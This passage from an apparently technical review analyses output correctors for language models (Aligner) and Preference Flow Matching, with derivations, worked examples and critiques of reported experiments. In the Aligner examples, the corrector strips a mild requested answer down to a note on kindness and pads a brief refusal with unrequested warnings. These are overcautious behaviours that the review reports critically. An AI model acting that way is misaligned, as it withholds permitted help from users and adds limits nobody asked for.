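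The result shows that one direction controls the amount of change, but not what kind of change it is. The plot's scale runs up to 4, and the ratio can exceed 1 only if the output is longer than the draft. In one correction that Ji and colleagues print, a 13-word answer becomes about 95 words, which takes at least 82 insertions and gives a ratio above 6. A vector that only made the corrector write more could therefore produce a similar line. $V_c$ may also partly encode tone, because the two runs used to extract it differ in content as well as in whether the corrector is copying, and corrections tend to be gentler and more cautious than drafts.

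Written instructions also influence the corrector. Ji and colleagues told the trained corrector to prioritize empathy, helpfulness or harmlessness while revising. For GPT-4's answers, they report that this improved empathy by 17.7% and helpfulness by 21.7% over the uninstructed corrector, but harmlessness by only 0.2%. The corrector evidently kept some ability to follow instructions after training on one fixed template.

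### When a small correction is certain to help

Ji and colleagues say that the corrector learns the "correctional residuals" between worse and better answers. In forecasting, a residual is an actual number, the true value minus the prediction, and there is an exact condition for when adding a correction reduces the error. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Forecast After the Forecast*, derive it for a frozen forecaster $F$ with a small trained adapter $g$. The corrected forecast is $F(X)+\delta g(X)$, where $\delta$ sets the size of the step. With $r=Y-F(X)$ for the residual, half the average squared error is

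$$R(\delta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|r\|^2-\delta\,\mathbb{E}\langle r,g\rangle+\tfrac12\,\delta^2\,\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2$$

The inner product $\langle r,g\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds them up, so it is positive when the correction points broadly toward the true value. A positive step lowers the average error exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\langle r,g\rangle>0\quad\text{and}\quad 0<\delta<\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}\langle r,g\rangle}{\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2}$$

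The best step is half the upper limit.

Suppose a forecast of electricity demand is 3 units too low on Monday and 1 unit too high on Tuesday, and the adapter's corrections are +4 and +2. Multiplying the correction needed each day (+3 and −1) by the adapter's correction gives 12 and −2, which average 5. The squares of the adapter's corrections average 10. Scaling the adapter's corrections by any $\delta$ between 0 and 1 therefore reduces the mean squared error, and 0.5 is best. At 0.5 the remaining errors are 1 and −2, and the mean squared error falls from 5 to 2.5. At 1 the errors are −1 and −3, and the mean squared error is 5 again. A larger $\delta$ makes the forecasts worse than they were without the adapter.

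Tuesday's forecast gets worse even at the best step, because the condition concerns only the average. Liang and colleagues also prove a version for individual forecasts, but it requires the correction to be in the right direction for that forecast. In that version, the permitted step shrinks as the error shrinks, so a perfect forecast cannot be changed at all. Their adapter also uses a squashing function to keep each entry of $g$ between −1 and 1, so no predicted value can move by more than $\delta$. By contrast, Aligner's loss does not penalize the size of an edit.

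For text this is only an analogy. An edit that deletes the word "not" can't be applied at 40% strength, and the length of an edit doesn't determine how much it changes the meaning, since changing one word can reverse an answer and a long rewrite can preserve it. A question also has many good answers, so there is no single target for measuring a residual, and a judge reports which answer is better, not a squared distance. The steering coefficient $\alpha$ is Aligner's closest equivalent to $\delta$, since it scales the amount of change continuously. But Ji and colleagues measured how much the text changed as $\alpha$ varied, not whether the answers improved.

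Still, the forecasting case shows that a corrector can fail by changing the wrong thing or by changing too much. The second failure is more likely when the draft was already good.

### Good drafts, unusable drafts and refusals

Ji and colleagues print eight corrections in full, presumably ones they considered representative or better. In one, a user is proud of having built a shelf from odd parts. Llama2-70B-Chat congratulates the user and offers help with questions about the shelf's stability or durability. This is a good answer. Aligner-13B copies the first three sentences word for word, then replaces the offer to discuss stability with an unfounded assurance that the shelf will be sturdy. It ends with a sentence of more than 60 words about wanting to help people achieve their goals, "even if it means simply lending an ear (or two)", which becomes ungrammatical.

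The rambling is probably related to the frequency penalty of 1.2 that Ji and colleagues used when generating the text. In the usual implementation, this penalty subtracts 1.2 from a token's score for each time the token has already appeared in the output. The shelf correction uses "and" four times and a comma six times before its last sentence. By then, the penalty alone cuts the odds of "and" relative to an unused token by a factor of about 120, and the odds of a comma by a factor of about 1,300. The last sentence contains no commas, writes "&" for "and", and joins its clauses with a dash and brackets. A penalty like this also works against copying in general, because a faithful copy of a long draft has to repeat common words.

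GPT-4, the judge, might not have counted this as a failure. On the set of emotional conversations that such examples come from, Aligner-13B had a net win rate of 94.6% over Llama2-70B-Chat's own answers, so it lost at most 2.7% of the comparisons. Either the shelf example is one of those losses or GPT-4 preferred the rambling version.

Over-correction can also change the substance of an answer. When a parent writes that their daughter watched YouTube after being told not to, Alpaca-7B advises taking away her tablet privileges. This advice is blunt but not harmful, and many parents would agree with it. Aligner-7B rewrites it to recommend an honest conversation instead of taking the tablet away, but then suggests a system for her to earn her privileges back, which makes sense only if the parent has taken them away. In another example, a user asks for a clever way to insult someone's intelligence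 without offensive language. GPT-4 suggests a mild line about the other person having "an interesting perspective" and adds a note about kindness. Aligner-7B removes the line and keeps the note, leaving the user's question unanswered.

Average lengths suggest a similar pull toward patterns the corrector learned in training. The average length of Claude 2's answers rose from 26 to 90, while that of Llama2-70B-Chat's fell from 286 to 210. Across the eleven base models, the averages ranged from 26 to 286 before correction and from 66 to 210 afterwards. Some short answers surely needed more detail and some long ones needed cutting, but the range would also narrow if the corrector rewrote good drafts toward the length typical of its training data.

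When a draft starts from a wrong premise, the corrector should copy none of it. For example, when a user asks how to cause someone emotional trauma by physical means without being arrested, Alpaca-7B lists actions such as slapping, biting and kicking. Aligner-7B discards the whole list, calls such actions harmful and unethical, and recommends talking to the person respectfully. This is the right decision, and an easy one for a small model, because much the same reply would suit hundreds of harmful questions.

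Factual errors are harder to correct. If the draft about boiled eggs had explained how to poach one, the corrector would have to discard everything and know the boiling time itself. None of the eight examples tests this. Ji and colleagues argue that the corrector tends to copy unfamiliar material. Their reported gain of only 0.11% for Aligner-7B on GPT-4's answers to MATH, a set of school competition problems, is consistent with that, but also with the corrector repairing a few solutions and breaking about as many. Correction is also harder because the corrector writes from left to right and can't delete a false opening statement after copying it.

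When Aligner-7B corrects a refusal, the result depends on how much information the refusal contains. In one example, a user calls Black Lives Matter supporters thugs and asks why anyone should bother with the movement. Llama2-70B-Chat declines to answer but then explains what the movement is about. Aligner-7B drops the opening refusal, keeps the explanation and still objects to the insult, which is a clear improvement. It does less well when a user demands a social security number to steal an identity, because it copies the refusal almost exactly and then advises the user on how to protect their own bank account.

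When GPT-4 refuses in seven words to name "legit" brothels in Tokyo, the corrector Aligner-13B expands the refusal to nearly 100 words. The new version still refuses, but it also warns against sex with minors, which the user had not mentioned, and recommends joining a community group. The corrector probably learned to expand refusals from the human annotators' corrections, since the GPT-4 and Llama 2 editors had instructions to leave harmless answers unchanged. A bare refusal contains no facts to keep, so anything useful in the correction has to come from the corrector itself.

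## How flow matching moves dispreferred samples toward preferred ones

Preference Flow Matching (PFM) corrects an answer by moving it as a point in space rather than writing it out again. It learns a velocity for every position, so that points starting among the dispreferred answers move to where the preferred ones lie. Kim, Lee and colleagues applied PFM to images, simulated robots and movie reviews in *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* (NeurIPS 2024). Images and series of motor commands are already lists of numbers, but reviews are not, so for text they added an autoencoder, a network that encodes a text as 1,024 numbers and decodes such a list back into text.

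### Vector fields and straight paths

A vector field assigns a velocity to every point, like the current at each spot in a river. In flow matching the velocity $v(t,y)$ may also change with time $t$, which runs from 0 to 1. A point that drifts with the current obeys the differential equation

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=v(t,y)$$

Euler's method is the simplest way to solve this on a computer. It divides the time into $N$ short steps and at each one replaces $y$ with $y+v(t,y)/N$. If the velocity is 3 everywhere, a single step moves a point from 0 to exactly the right endpoint, 3. If the velocity changes along the way, an accurate result takes more steps.

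Each starting point leads to one end point, so the field defines a map $T$ from starts to ends. Random starting points therefore give random end points, and training adjusts the field so that the end points follow a target distribution when the starting points come from a source distribution.

Liu, Gong and Liu (2022), in *Flow Straight and Fast*, find such a field by ordinary regression. They take a point $y_0$ from the source and a point $y_1$ from the target and connect them with a straight path:

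$$y_t=(1-t)\,y_0+t\,y_1$$

A point on this path moves at the constant velocity $y_1-y_0$. A network $v_\theta$ receives only the time and the current position and has to predict that velocity, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(t,y_t)-(y_1-y_0)\big\|^2$$

Each update needs a pair of samples, a random time and one comparison of two vectors. Training does not involve solving the differential equation. In *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026) count this as a key advantage of the method.

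The network can't see where a path is heading, and several paths may pass through the same position at the same time. With a squared error, the best prediction is then the average of their velocities:

$$v^*(t,y)=\mathbb{E}\big[y_1-y_0\mid y_t=y\big]$$

Suppose the training data contains two equally common pairs of numbers, 0 with 3 and 1 with 2. At time ½ both paths are at 1.5, one with velocity 3 and the other with velocity 1, so the best prediction there is 2. The solutions of a well-behaved differential equation can't cross, because from any point at any moment there is only one way to continue. The flow therefore exchanges the partners. The point that starts at 0 ends at 2, and the point that starts at 1 ends at 3. (With exactly two pairs the paths touch at 1.5 and the continuation is ambiguous, but a little noise around each path settles it.)

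Neither point reaches its own partner, but half the end points are at 2 and half at 3, as in the target. More generally, Liu and colleagues prove that if $v_\theta$ equals $v^*$ and the equation has a unique solution, the drifting points have the same distribution as the straight paths at every time, so at time 1 they follow the target. The starting points must come from the source distribution used in training, a condition that *SIFR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with flows, also states. Liu and colleagues also show that exchanging partners never increases the average distance travelled, or the average of any other convex function of the displacement. In the example, the squared distances of 9 and 1 become 4 and 4.

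The exchanges also bend the paths, so an accurate solution takes more steps. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) describes the common remedy of training a second flow on the start and end points of the first. The second flow's paths are straighter because fewer of the lines joining the new pairs cross.

Losing track of which answers were paired does no harm with comparison pairs, since the two answers were independent anyway. It could matter more with correction pairs, because a draft might move to the edited version of another draft of the same answer, although short paths in a 1,024-dimensional space probably seldom meet.

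A flow has another limit that a token-by-token corrector doesn't. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that the flow of a well-behaved field can't change the topology of a distribution, so it can't cleanly split one connected cloud of points into two. In the extreme case, a base model answers a question with the same word every time. All these drafts are one point, so the flow sends them all to the same place. It can't change a third of them and leave the rest alone, whereas Aligner's corrector could, because it samples its output.

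### Training and applying a preference flow

PFM uses the dispreferred responses as the source and the preferred responses as the target. The field also takes the question $x$ as an input, so the direction of the push can depend on what the user asked. In training, Kim and colleagues repeat three steps until the field stops changing:

1. Draw a comparison pair $(x,y_l,y_w)$ from the dataset.
2. Draw a time $t$ between 0 and 1 and place a point at $(1-t)\,y_l+t\,y_w$, with a small amount of Gaussian noise.
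3. Adjust $\theta$ so that $v_\theta$ at this point comes closer to $y_w-y_l$.

Correcting an answer means drawing $y$ from the base model, solving the differential equation from $t=0$ to $t=1$ with a standard numerical solver, and returning the end point. For text, the encoder runs before the solver and the decoder after it.

The procedure uses no reward model and, like Aligner's corrector, needs only the base model's output. The noise added in step 2 gives the network some training data close to each path as well as on it.

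The theory covers one question at a time and assumes unlimited pairs for it. A text dataset often has only one pair per question, in which case the network has to learn how to move a sample from a given position mostly from pairs for other questions. No theorem covers how well it does this.

### The distribution of winners

Kim and colleagues' target is the distribution of preferred responses, which one can derive by counting. Suppose the base model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ writes both answers of each pair independently, and let $P(y\succ y')$ be the probability that the labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$. The average chance that answer $y$ beats a fresh answer from the base model is

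$$w(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]$$

An answer $y$ can become the winner of a pair in two ways. The base model writes it first and it beats the second answer, or the base model writes it second and it beats the first. Each has probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,w(y)$, so the winners follow

$$p_1(y)=2\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,w(y)$$

and by the same argument the losers follow $p_0(y)=2\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,(1-w(y))$. Kim and colleagues write both formulas with a proportionality sign. The constant is always 2, because every comparison has one winner and one loser, and so the average of $w$ over the base model's answers is exactly ½. The derivation needs nothing else about the labeller. In particular, it doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model.

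Drawing two answers from the base model and keeping the one the labeller picks gives a sample from $p_1$ without a flow. An ideal single pass of PFM, from dispreferred to preferred answers, is therefore equivalent to best-of-2 with the labeller as the scorer. Kim and colleagues do not make this connection, but it shows how much one pass can achieve. The flow has an advantage over actual best-of-2 because it needs only one draft and no scorer when it corrects an answer.

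Suppose 30% of the base model's answers to a question are good, the labeller prefers a good answer to a bad one with probability 0.9, and each of two answers of the same quality is equally likely to win. A good answer is paired with another good one 30% of the time and a bad one 70% of the time, so its average chance of winning is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78. Either answer in a pair can be the winner, so the share of good answers among the winners is 2 × 0.3 × 0.78, or 46.8%.

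A second pass, with new pairs drawn from the improved answers, raises the share to 66.7%, a third to 84.5%, and a fourth to 95.0%. Each pass compares two winners of the previous round, so after $n$ ideal passes the output has the same distribution as the winner of a knockout tournament among $2^n$ independent base answers.

Because $w$ can't exceed 1, a single pass at most doubles the probability of any answer. If the base model writes an excellent answer once in a thousand attempts, the ideal flow produces it at most twice in a thousand. The divergence from the base model is small as well. It is largest when the labeller ranks all answers in a strict order and never errs, in which case $w$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and

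$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\int_0^1 2w\ln(2w)\,dw=\ln 2-\tfrac12\approx 0.19\text{ nats}$$

Ties, noisy labels and inconsistent preferences all pull the values of $w$ toward ½, which reduces the divergence. The divergence is 0.06 nats in the example with 30% good answers, while best-of-16 with a perfect scorer can reach about 1.8 nats.

### Deterministic preferences and a bounded objective

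Kim and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 relates this target to the KL-regularised objective of ordinary preference training. The winners' distribution is the solution of

$$p_1=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log w(y)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

By the formula for $p_1$, $\log w(y)$ equals $\log\frac{p_1(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-\log 2$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and leaves $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_1)-\log 2$, which is highest when $\pi=p_1$. So PFM's target is the distribution that maximizes the RLHF objective with $\log w$ as the reward and $\beta$ fixed at 1.

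RLHF and DPO under the Bradley–Terry model have a different reward. Written in terms of preference probabilities, their objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{P(y\succ y')}{1-P(y\succ y')}\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The expression in brackets is the log-odds of a win. As the labeller's preference for one answer approaches certainty, the log-odds grow without limit, and no value of $\beta$ is large enough to constrain the model. In contrast, $w$ is a probability, so $\log w$ is never above zero.

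The difference is visible in the earlier example, where 30% of the base model's answers are good:

| Labeller prefers good to bad | RLHF optimum at β = 1 | Ideal single pass of PFM |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 79.4% good | 46.8% good |
| 99.9% of the time | 99.8% good | 51.0% good |
| Always | 100% good | 51.0% good |

Moving to 100% good answers would be the better outcome here if the preferences were real, but Kim and colleagues worry about small datasets. A labeller who would choose an answer 70% of the time may well choose it in all three comparisons in the dataset. The estimated preference is then 100%, the log-odds are infinite, and the fine-tuned model moves toward that answer because of three labels. They call this reward overfitting. Their target distribution can't change as much, because winning every comparison only doubles an answer's probability.

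The same cap limits how much a single pass can improve the model when the labels are reliable. With a labeller who never errs, the model could in principle go from 30% good answers to 100%, but one ideal pass of PFM reaches only 51%.

Kim and colleagues note that Identity Preference Optimization, an earlier variant of DPO, also has a bounded objective because it uses the preference probability itself in place of the log-odds. Theorem 4.1 describes only the distribution that an ideal flow would reach. A network fitted to limited data can still be wrong, for example by pushing drafts toward peculiarities of the few preferred responses in its training data.

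### Training on losers, starting from base samples

Two premises of this theory are weak. Kim and colleagues discuss the mismatch behind the first premise, but the calculations below are not from their paper.

The flow learns to carry losers to winners, but at inference it starts from whatever the base model writes. Nobody has labelled those drafts, so PFM can't select the losers among them. Adding the formulas for $p_0$ and $p_1$ gives

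$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)=\tfrac12\,p_0(y)+\tfrac12\,p_1(y)$$

The base model's samples are an even mixture of dispreferred and preferred responses. The flow moves the dispreferred half to the preferred distribution, as intended. It also moves the preferred half, using a vector field that was fitted to move dispreferred samples, and there is no theoretical guarantee of where that half ends up.

Kim and colleagues argue that the output is still "theoretically guaranteed" to follow $p_1$ because, unless preferences are deterministic, any base sample could also have been a loser, so the field has training data at its position. (The condition they print on the two supports seems to be the reverse of the one this argument uses.) This rules out starting points where the field is undefined, but it doesn't make the starting samples occur in the same proportions as in training, which the guarantee that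 Liu and colleagues prove requires.

In the running example, 13.2% of the losers are good, compared with 30% of all base samples and 46.8% of the winners. Many different maps turn the losers into the winners exactly, and they give different results on base samples:

| What the flow does | Bad drafts it makes good | Good drafts it makes bad | Good outputs from losers | Good outputs from base samples |
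|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every good draft good | 38.7% | 0% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| Ignores the quality of the draft | 46.8% | 53.2% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Makes every good draft bad | 53.9% | 100% | 46.8% | 37.7% |

All three fully satisfy the training guarantee. The last is contrived. Flows tend to avoid long detours, so something close to the first seems more likely when good and bad answers lie in separate regions. In that case, the mismatch will help on average, and PFM can do better than best-of-2.

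Flow matching can still harm individual drafts, particularly the best ones. Suppose answers differ only in their level of detail, the base model's answers are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1, and the labeller always picks the one closer to 0.75. Paths can't cross on a single scale, so the flow keeps the answers in order and sends the loser at any percentile to the winner at the same percentile. In this example, 87.5% of losers lie below 0.75, and the winner at that percentile is at about 0.90. A draft at 0.75, the labeller's ideal, therefore moves to about 0.90.

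This is the same over-correction of good drafts that affects Aligner, and it occurs here even though the flow has no estimation error. A draft at 0.75 is never the dispreferred response, so no training path starts there, and the flow pushes it in the way that suits nearby drafts. The average result is still good, since corrected answers across all base samples would beat a fresh base answer about 70% of the time, compared with 67% for best-of-2. Text has far more than one dimension, which gives a flow more room to treat good and bad drafts differently, so the example shows only that the problem can occur.

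Changing the training data would remove the mismatch. In a random half of the training examples, the winner could serve as its own starting point, with a target velocity of zero. Each starting point would then be a random member of its pair, which is a base sample, so Liu and colleagues' guarantee would apply to the way PFM is used. The flow would also be trained on drafts it should leave unchanged, much as Aligner's corrector is in its identity warm-up. Kim and colleagues do not report testing this variant. In one control task, they instead gave the flow real losers at inference, but this requires knowing the true reward.

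### Repeated passes and where they lead

One pass is limited to the strength of best-of-2, so Kim and colleagues propose repeating the process. They sample pairs from the corrected answers, have them labelled, train a new flow and continue. With $p^{(0)}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the ideal result of pass $n$ is

$$p^{(n)}(y)=2\,p^{(n-1)}(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p^{(n-1)}}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]$$

According to their Theorem 4.2, this sequence converges to the uniform distribution over the answers with the highest $w$, which are the ones most likely to beat a random answer from the original base model. They conclude that repetition gradually removes the KL penalty, as if $\beta$ went to zero.

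The proof contains an error, which is in both the conference paper and the preprint, *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* (2024). It considers a limit $p^*$ of the sequence and sets the average chance that one draw from $p^*$ beats another to 1:

$$\iint p^*(y)\,p^*(y')\,P(y\succ y')\,dy'\,dy=1$$

The two draws come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to win and the average is ½ for any $p^*$. However, the proof's argument that $p^*$ must concentrate on the best answers uses a value of 1.

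Its other argument is that a limit must be a fixed point, a distribution that another pass leaves unchanged, and it wrongly claims that only the best answers can form one. Any distribution that puts all its probability on one answer is a fixed point, even if the answer is terrible, because both members of every pair are then identical and choosing between them changes nothing.

Much of the theorem still holds under Bradley–Terry preferences, despite the error in the proof. An answer with a higher reward is then more likely to win against any opponent, so its probability grows relative to that of lower-reward answers in each pass, whatever the current mixture. If the number of possible answers is finite, the ones with the highest reward eventually have all the probability.

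The limiting distribution need not be uniform, though. If the base model writes one of two equally good answers 20% of the time and the other 10%, both probabilities grow by the same factor in every pass, so their ratio stays at two to one and they end at two thirds and one third.

Without Bradley–Terry preferences, the sequence can converge to the wrong answer. For example, a base model might give three answers, A, B and C, equally often, while the labeller prefers A to B and A to C with probability 0.51, and B to C with probability 0.99. If a comparison between identical answers counts as a toss-up, $w$ is 0.507 for A, 0.660 for B and 0.333 for C. By Theorem 4.2, the process should then end at B, even though the labeller slightly favours A over both B and C.

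At first B gains, mainly by beating C. Its share rises from 33% to 44% in the first pass and to about 64% by the sixth. By then C has almost vanished, leaving mostly A and B. Because A beats B 51% of the time, A overtakes B at about the 35th pass, reaches 90% after roughly 145 passes, and continues toward 100%.

One could argue that A should win, since the labeller prefers it to each of the others. Under the theorem, B wins because answers are scored against the base model's original mixture, whereas each pass scores them against the current one. In practice, nobody would run 35 passes with new labels, which is equivalent to a tournament with $2^{35}$ (about 34 billion) answers. Over the first few passes, the process does favour B.

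If the preferences form a cycle, with A usually beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, the process may not converge. If the three answers start out unequally common, each keeps becoming the most common in turn.

New labels after every pass are expensive, and for text Kim and colleagues instead applied the same trained flow several times in a row. Theorem 4.2 doesn't cover this procedure. On the scale of detail, new labels make the answers gather around the ideal of 0.75, because the later flows learn to correct answers that now have too much detail. The original flow moves answers upward from every point between 0 and 1, since the dispreferred answers it trained on mostly had too little detail. Applying it five times moves the perfect draft from 0.75 to 0.96. Further applications push almost every draft toward 1, where an answer beats only half of the base model's own answers.

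## Tests of preference flows on images, control and text

Kim and colleagues tested PFM on handwritten digits, simulated robots and movie reviews. A classifier or a script, rather than a person, labelled each pair by comparing the two samples' numerical scores, so the preferences never form cycles and contain little or no noise. This makes the results easy to check, but the tests don't cover inconsistent preferences, where avoiding the Bradley–Terry assumption should matter most.

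### Points on a plane and handwritten digits

The first test was a two-dimensional demonstration. The true reward had eight peaks, and the base model was a mixture of Gaussians that covered them only roughly. The reward model trained for RLHF was wrong in areas where it had no training samples, and the fine-tuned model drifted into those areas. DPO also failed to match the preferences. PFM's outputs stayed close to the preferred samples in the training data, as its target distribution requires.

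For the image test, Kim and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a small pretrained generator that draws a requested digit. They generated pairs of images for each digit and marked as preferred the one to which LeNet, an early digit recogniser, gave the higher probability of being that digit. The flow then learned to turn the less recognisable image into the more recognisable one.

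One pass through the preference flow gave higher preference scores and cleaner digits than fine-tuning the generator with RLHF or DPO, and DPO's images collapsed when $\beta$ was small. After two passes the scores were nearly perfect. This roughly matches the theory, in which two ideal passes are equivalent to keeping the best of four images. If a third of the generator's images were unreadable and the labels were always right, only $(1/3)^4$, or about 1%, would still be unreadable after two passes.

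The preference score measures how recognisable each digit is but not how varied the digits are, so a flow that turned every 3 into the same neat 3 would score perfectly.

### Simulated robots

For the control experiment, Kim and colleagues used 12 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded robot movements. The datasets cover four simulated robots, each with recordings of random, medium and expert quality. For each dataset, they trained a base model to imitate the recorded actions. They then drew 1,000 pairs of ten-step action sequences from the base model, with both sequences in a pair starting from the same state. A script labelled the sequence with the higher true reward as preferred. To control the robot, the base model generates a sequence of actions, which the flow adjusts before the robot acts.

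The tests included two other baselines. One was the base model fine-tuned with DPO, using the best $\beta$ from a search between 0.01 and 100. The other was a separate model trained to imitate only the preferred sequences. On D4RL's scale, 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The averages below come from five training runs per dataset.

| Quality of recordings | Base model | DPO | Base model with flow | Imitating preferred sequences only |
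|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.62 | 9.60 | 10.84 | 8.79 |
| Medium | 61.08 | 66.13 | 67.89 | 61.05 |
| Expert | 109.19 | 111.75 | 110.58 | 38.06 |
| All 12 datasets | 59.97 | 62.49 | 63.10 | 35.97 |

The flow raised the base model's average by 3.1 points without changing its weights, while DPO raised it by 2.5. The flow's small lead comes entirely from one robot, the one-legged hopper. On the nine datasets for the other robots, DPO is ahead by about 0.3 points on average. The flow's results varied less between training runs in some cases, such as on the medium ant dataset, where the standard deviation was 2.5 points for the flow and 13.9 for DPO.

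Kim and colleagues show an episode in which the DPO model's implicit reward was far too high just before the ant robot took a bad action. They present this as an example of the reward overfitting that PFM avoids. But this is only one episode, and DPO scored higher than PFM on the expert ant dataset, 135.0 to 132.2.

The 35.97 in the last column is weaker evidence than it looks for the advantage of a flow over imitating the preferred samples. Nearly all of the deficit comes from the expert datasets, where the preferred sequences are at least as good as the base model's average behavior. The likely cause is too little data, because the imitation model learned from scratch on 1,000 short sequences per dataset while the base model learned from the full recordings. Fine-tuning the base model on the preferred sequences would have been a fairer comparison.

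### Starting from losers or from all samples

The robot experiments also test the mismatch between training on losers and starting from base samples. On the two-legged walker2d robot, where PFM had the most difficulty, Kim and colleagues drew two sequences at each state, used the true reward to find the worse one, and started the flow from it. They compared this with "planning", which draws two sequences and uses the better one, equivalent to best-of-2 with a perfect scorer.

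| Walker2d recordings | Base model | Flow from base samples | Flow from losers | Best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.47 | 1.77 | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Medium | 60.35 | 72.59 | 80.58 | 76.27 |
| Expert | 108.62 | 108.38 | 109.19 | 109.08 |
| Average | 56.81 | 60.91 | 63.93 | 62.43 |

Starting from losers gave a higher score on all three datasets, so the mismatch seems to hurt performance on this robot. The evidence is weak for the medium recordings, where the scores from base samples had a standard deviation of 15.8 points across runs. It is clearer for the expert recordings, but the difference there is less than one point.

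An ideal flow from losers has exactly the same output distribution as best-of-2, so the 1.5-point difference between the last two columns is either noise or a side effect of imperfect training, such as the network smoothing jittery actions by averaging over them. Kim and colleagues conclude from the difference that a flow can do better than an exhaustive search, but the search covers only two sequences. The difference also has no practical use, because anyone who can identify the worse of two sequences already has the better one.

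Their explanation for the small gains on expert data is also doubtful. They argue that a near-optimal sample has almost no chance of coming from the distribution of losers. But every pair has a loser, so half of the base model's samples are losers however good the model is. A simpler explanation is that an expert's sequences differ little in quality, which leaves the flow little to learn or improve.

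### Flow to Better

In *Flow to Better*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had already trained a diffusion model to turn worse robot behavior into better behavior. The model takes a complete recording of a robot's movements as input, then produces a better one by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. Because the noise differs each time, the model can produce several different improvements of the same recording, whereas PFM always turns a given sample into the same output.

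Zhang and colleagues used very few labels, 15 comparisons for each D4RL task and 30 for each task in MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a robot arm manipulates objects. Their method stretches these labels in four steps:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry score for whole recordings to the labelled comparisons.
2. Score all the unlabelled recordings and sort them into blocks from worst to best.
3. Train the diffusion model on pairs from neighbouring blocks, so that every pair has a similar gap in quality.
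4. Improve the best recordings several times over, then train an ordinary policy to imitate the results.

The last step means that correction happens only while preparing training data. The robot runs the imitating policy by itself, without a corrector.

On six D4RL datasets the method averaged 85.5, compared with 79.5 for the best other preference-based method and 90.3 for a strong method with access to the true rewards. It beat all the other preference-based methods only on the two hopper datasets, and at least one of them did slightly better on each of the remaining four. The MetaWorld results are more convincing, with an average success rate of 70%, compared with 37% for the best other preference-based method and 61% for the best method that used true rewards.

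### Movie reviews

The text experiment is the closest to output correction for language models. The base model was GPT-2 fine-tuned on IMDB movie reviews, and the aim was to make its reviews more positive. For each training pair, Kim and colleagues picked two IMDB reviews at random and used a sentiment classifier to mark the more positive one as preferred.

A pretrained autoencoder based on the T5 language model turned each review into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The researchers arranged this vector as a 32 × 32 grid and treated it as an image, so they could use the same kind of flow network as in the digit experiment. The network has 1.5 million parameters, about 1.2% of GPT-2's 124 million. This count excludes the autoencoder, which needed no further training but has to run on every review.

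They compared the flow with RLHF using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and also applied the flow to the PPO model's reviews. The table gives the classifier's average score over 100 reviews, with higher scores for more positive reviews.

| Model that wrote the draft | No flow | One pass | Five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on reviews | −0.36 | 0.64 | 2.75 |
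| The same model after PPO | 2.02 | 2.18 | 2.79 |

GPT-4 also compared reviews in pairs and judged which was more positive. After one pass, the flow's reviews beat the base model's in all 100 comparisons. Against the PPO model's reviews, they won 2% of the time after one pass and 85% after five. Applying the flow to the PPO model's reviews produced versions that beat the originals 99% of the time after one pass and every time after five.

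These results show that the flow can shift sentiment and that a flow trained once can work on drafts from two versions of GPT-2. Whether it beats PPO in general is unclear, because PPO's score depends on how long it is trained and how strong its KL penalty is.

The 100% win rates also need careful interpretation, because Kim and colleagues do not say whether GPT-4 compared each output with its own draft. If it did, a 100% win rate is plausible, since an ideal flow would make every draft more positive in one pass if sentiment were a single scale. Under the same assumptions, the output would beat an unrelated review from the base model only about 79% of the time. Kim and colleagues also do not report swapping the order of the two reviews, a common check for whether a judge favours the first answer.

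The larger problem is that GPT-4 judged only which of the two reviews was more positive. Neither GPT-4 nor the classifier assessed whether a corrected review was fluent or still discussed the same film. A program that ignored the draft and returned an enthusiastic review from the dataset would score very well on both measures.

The training data does little to teach the flow to preserve a draft's content. The two reviews in a pair are independent and usually concern different films. At the start of a path, the ideal velocity points from the draft toward the average vector of all the more positive reviews. That average is the same for any two drafts with equal scores, even if they are about different films. Details of the draft can survive because the paths of different drafts don't cross, but the loss doesn't reward keeping them. The task also includes no question, so it doesn't test whether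 a flow can keep an answer relevant to one.

Two simple controls would have helped. Encoding and decoding a review without the flow would show how much the autoencoder alone changes the text. Replacing the flow with a fixed vector, the average encoding of preferred reviews minus that of dispreferred ones, would test whether the task requires a learned flow.

The best scores come from applying the same flow five times, a procedure the convergence theorem doesn't cover. Kim and colleagues found that this worked better than retraining after each pass. After five passes, the reviews that began at −0.36 and those that began at 2.02 have almost the same average score. The classifier's score may have a ceiling there, or repeated passes may push all drafts toward the same region of the vector space, in which case the reviews may also have become more alike. Because a more positive review always counts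 as better in this task, the results can't show whether repeated passes overshoot.

### Later methods change the generator

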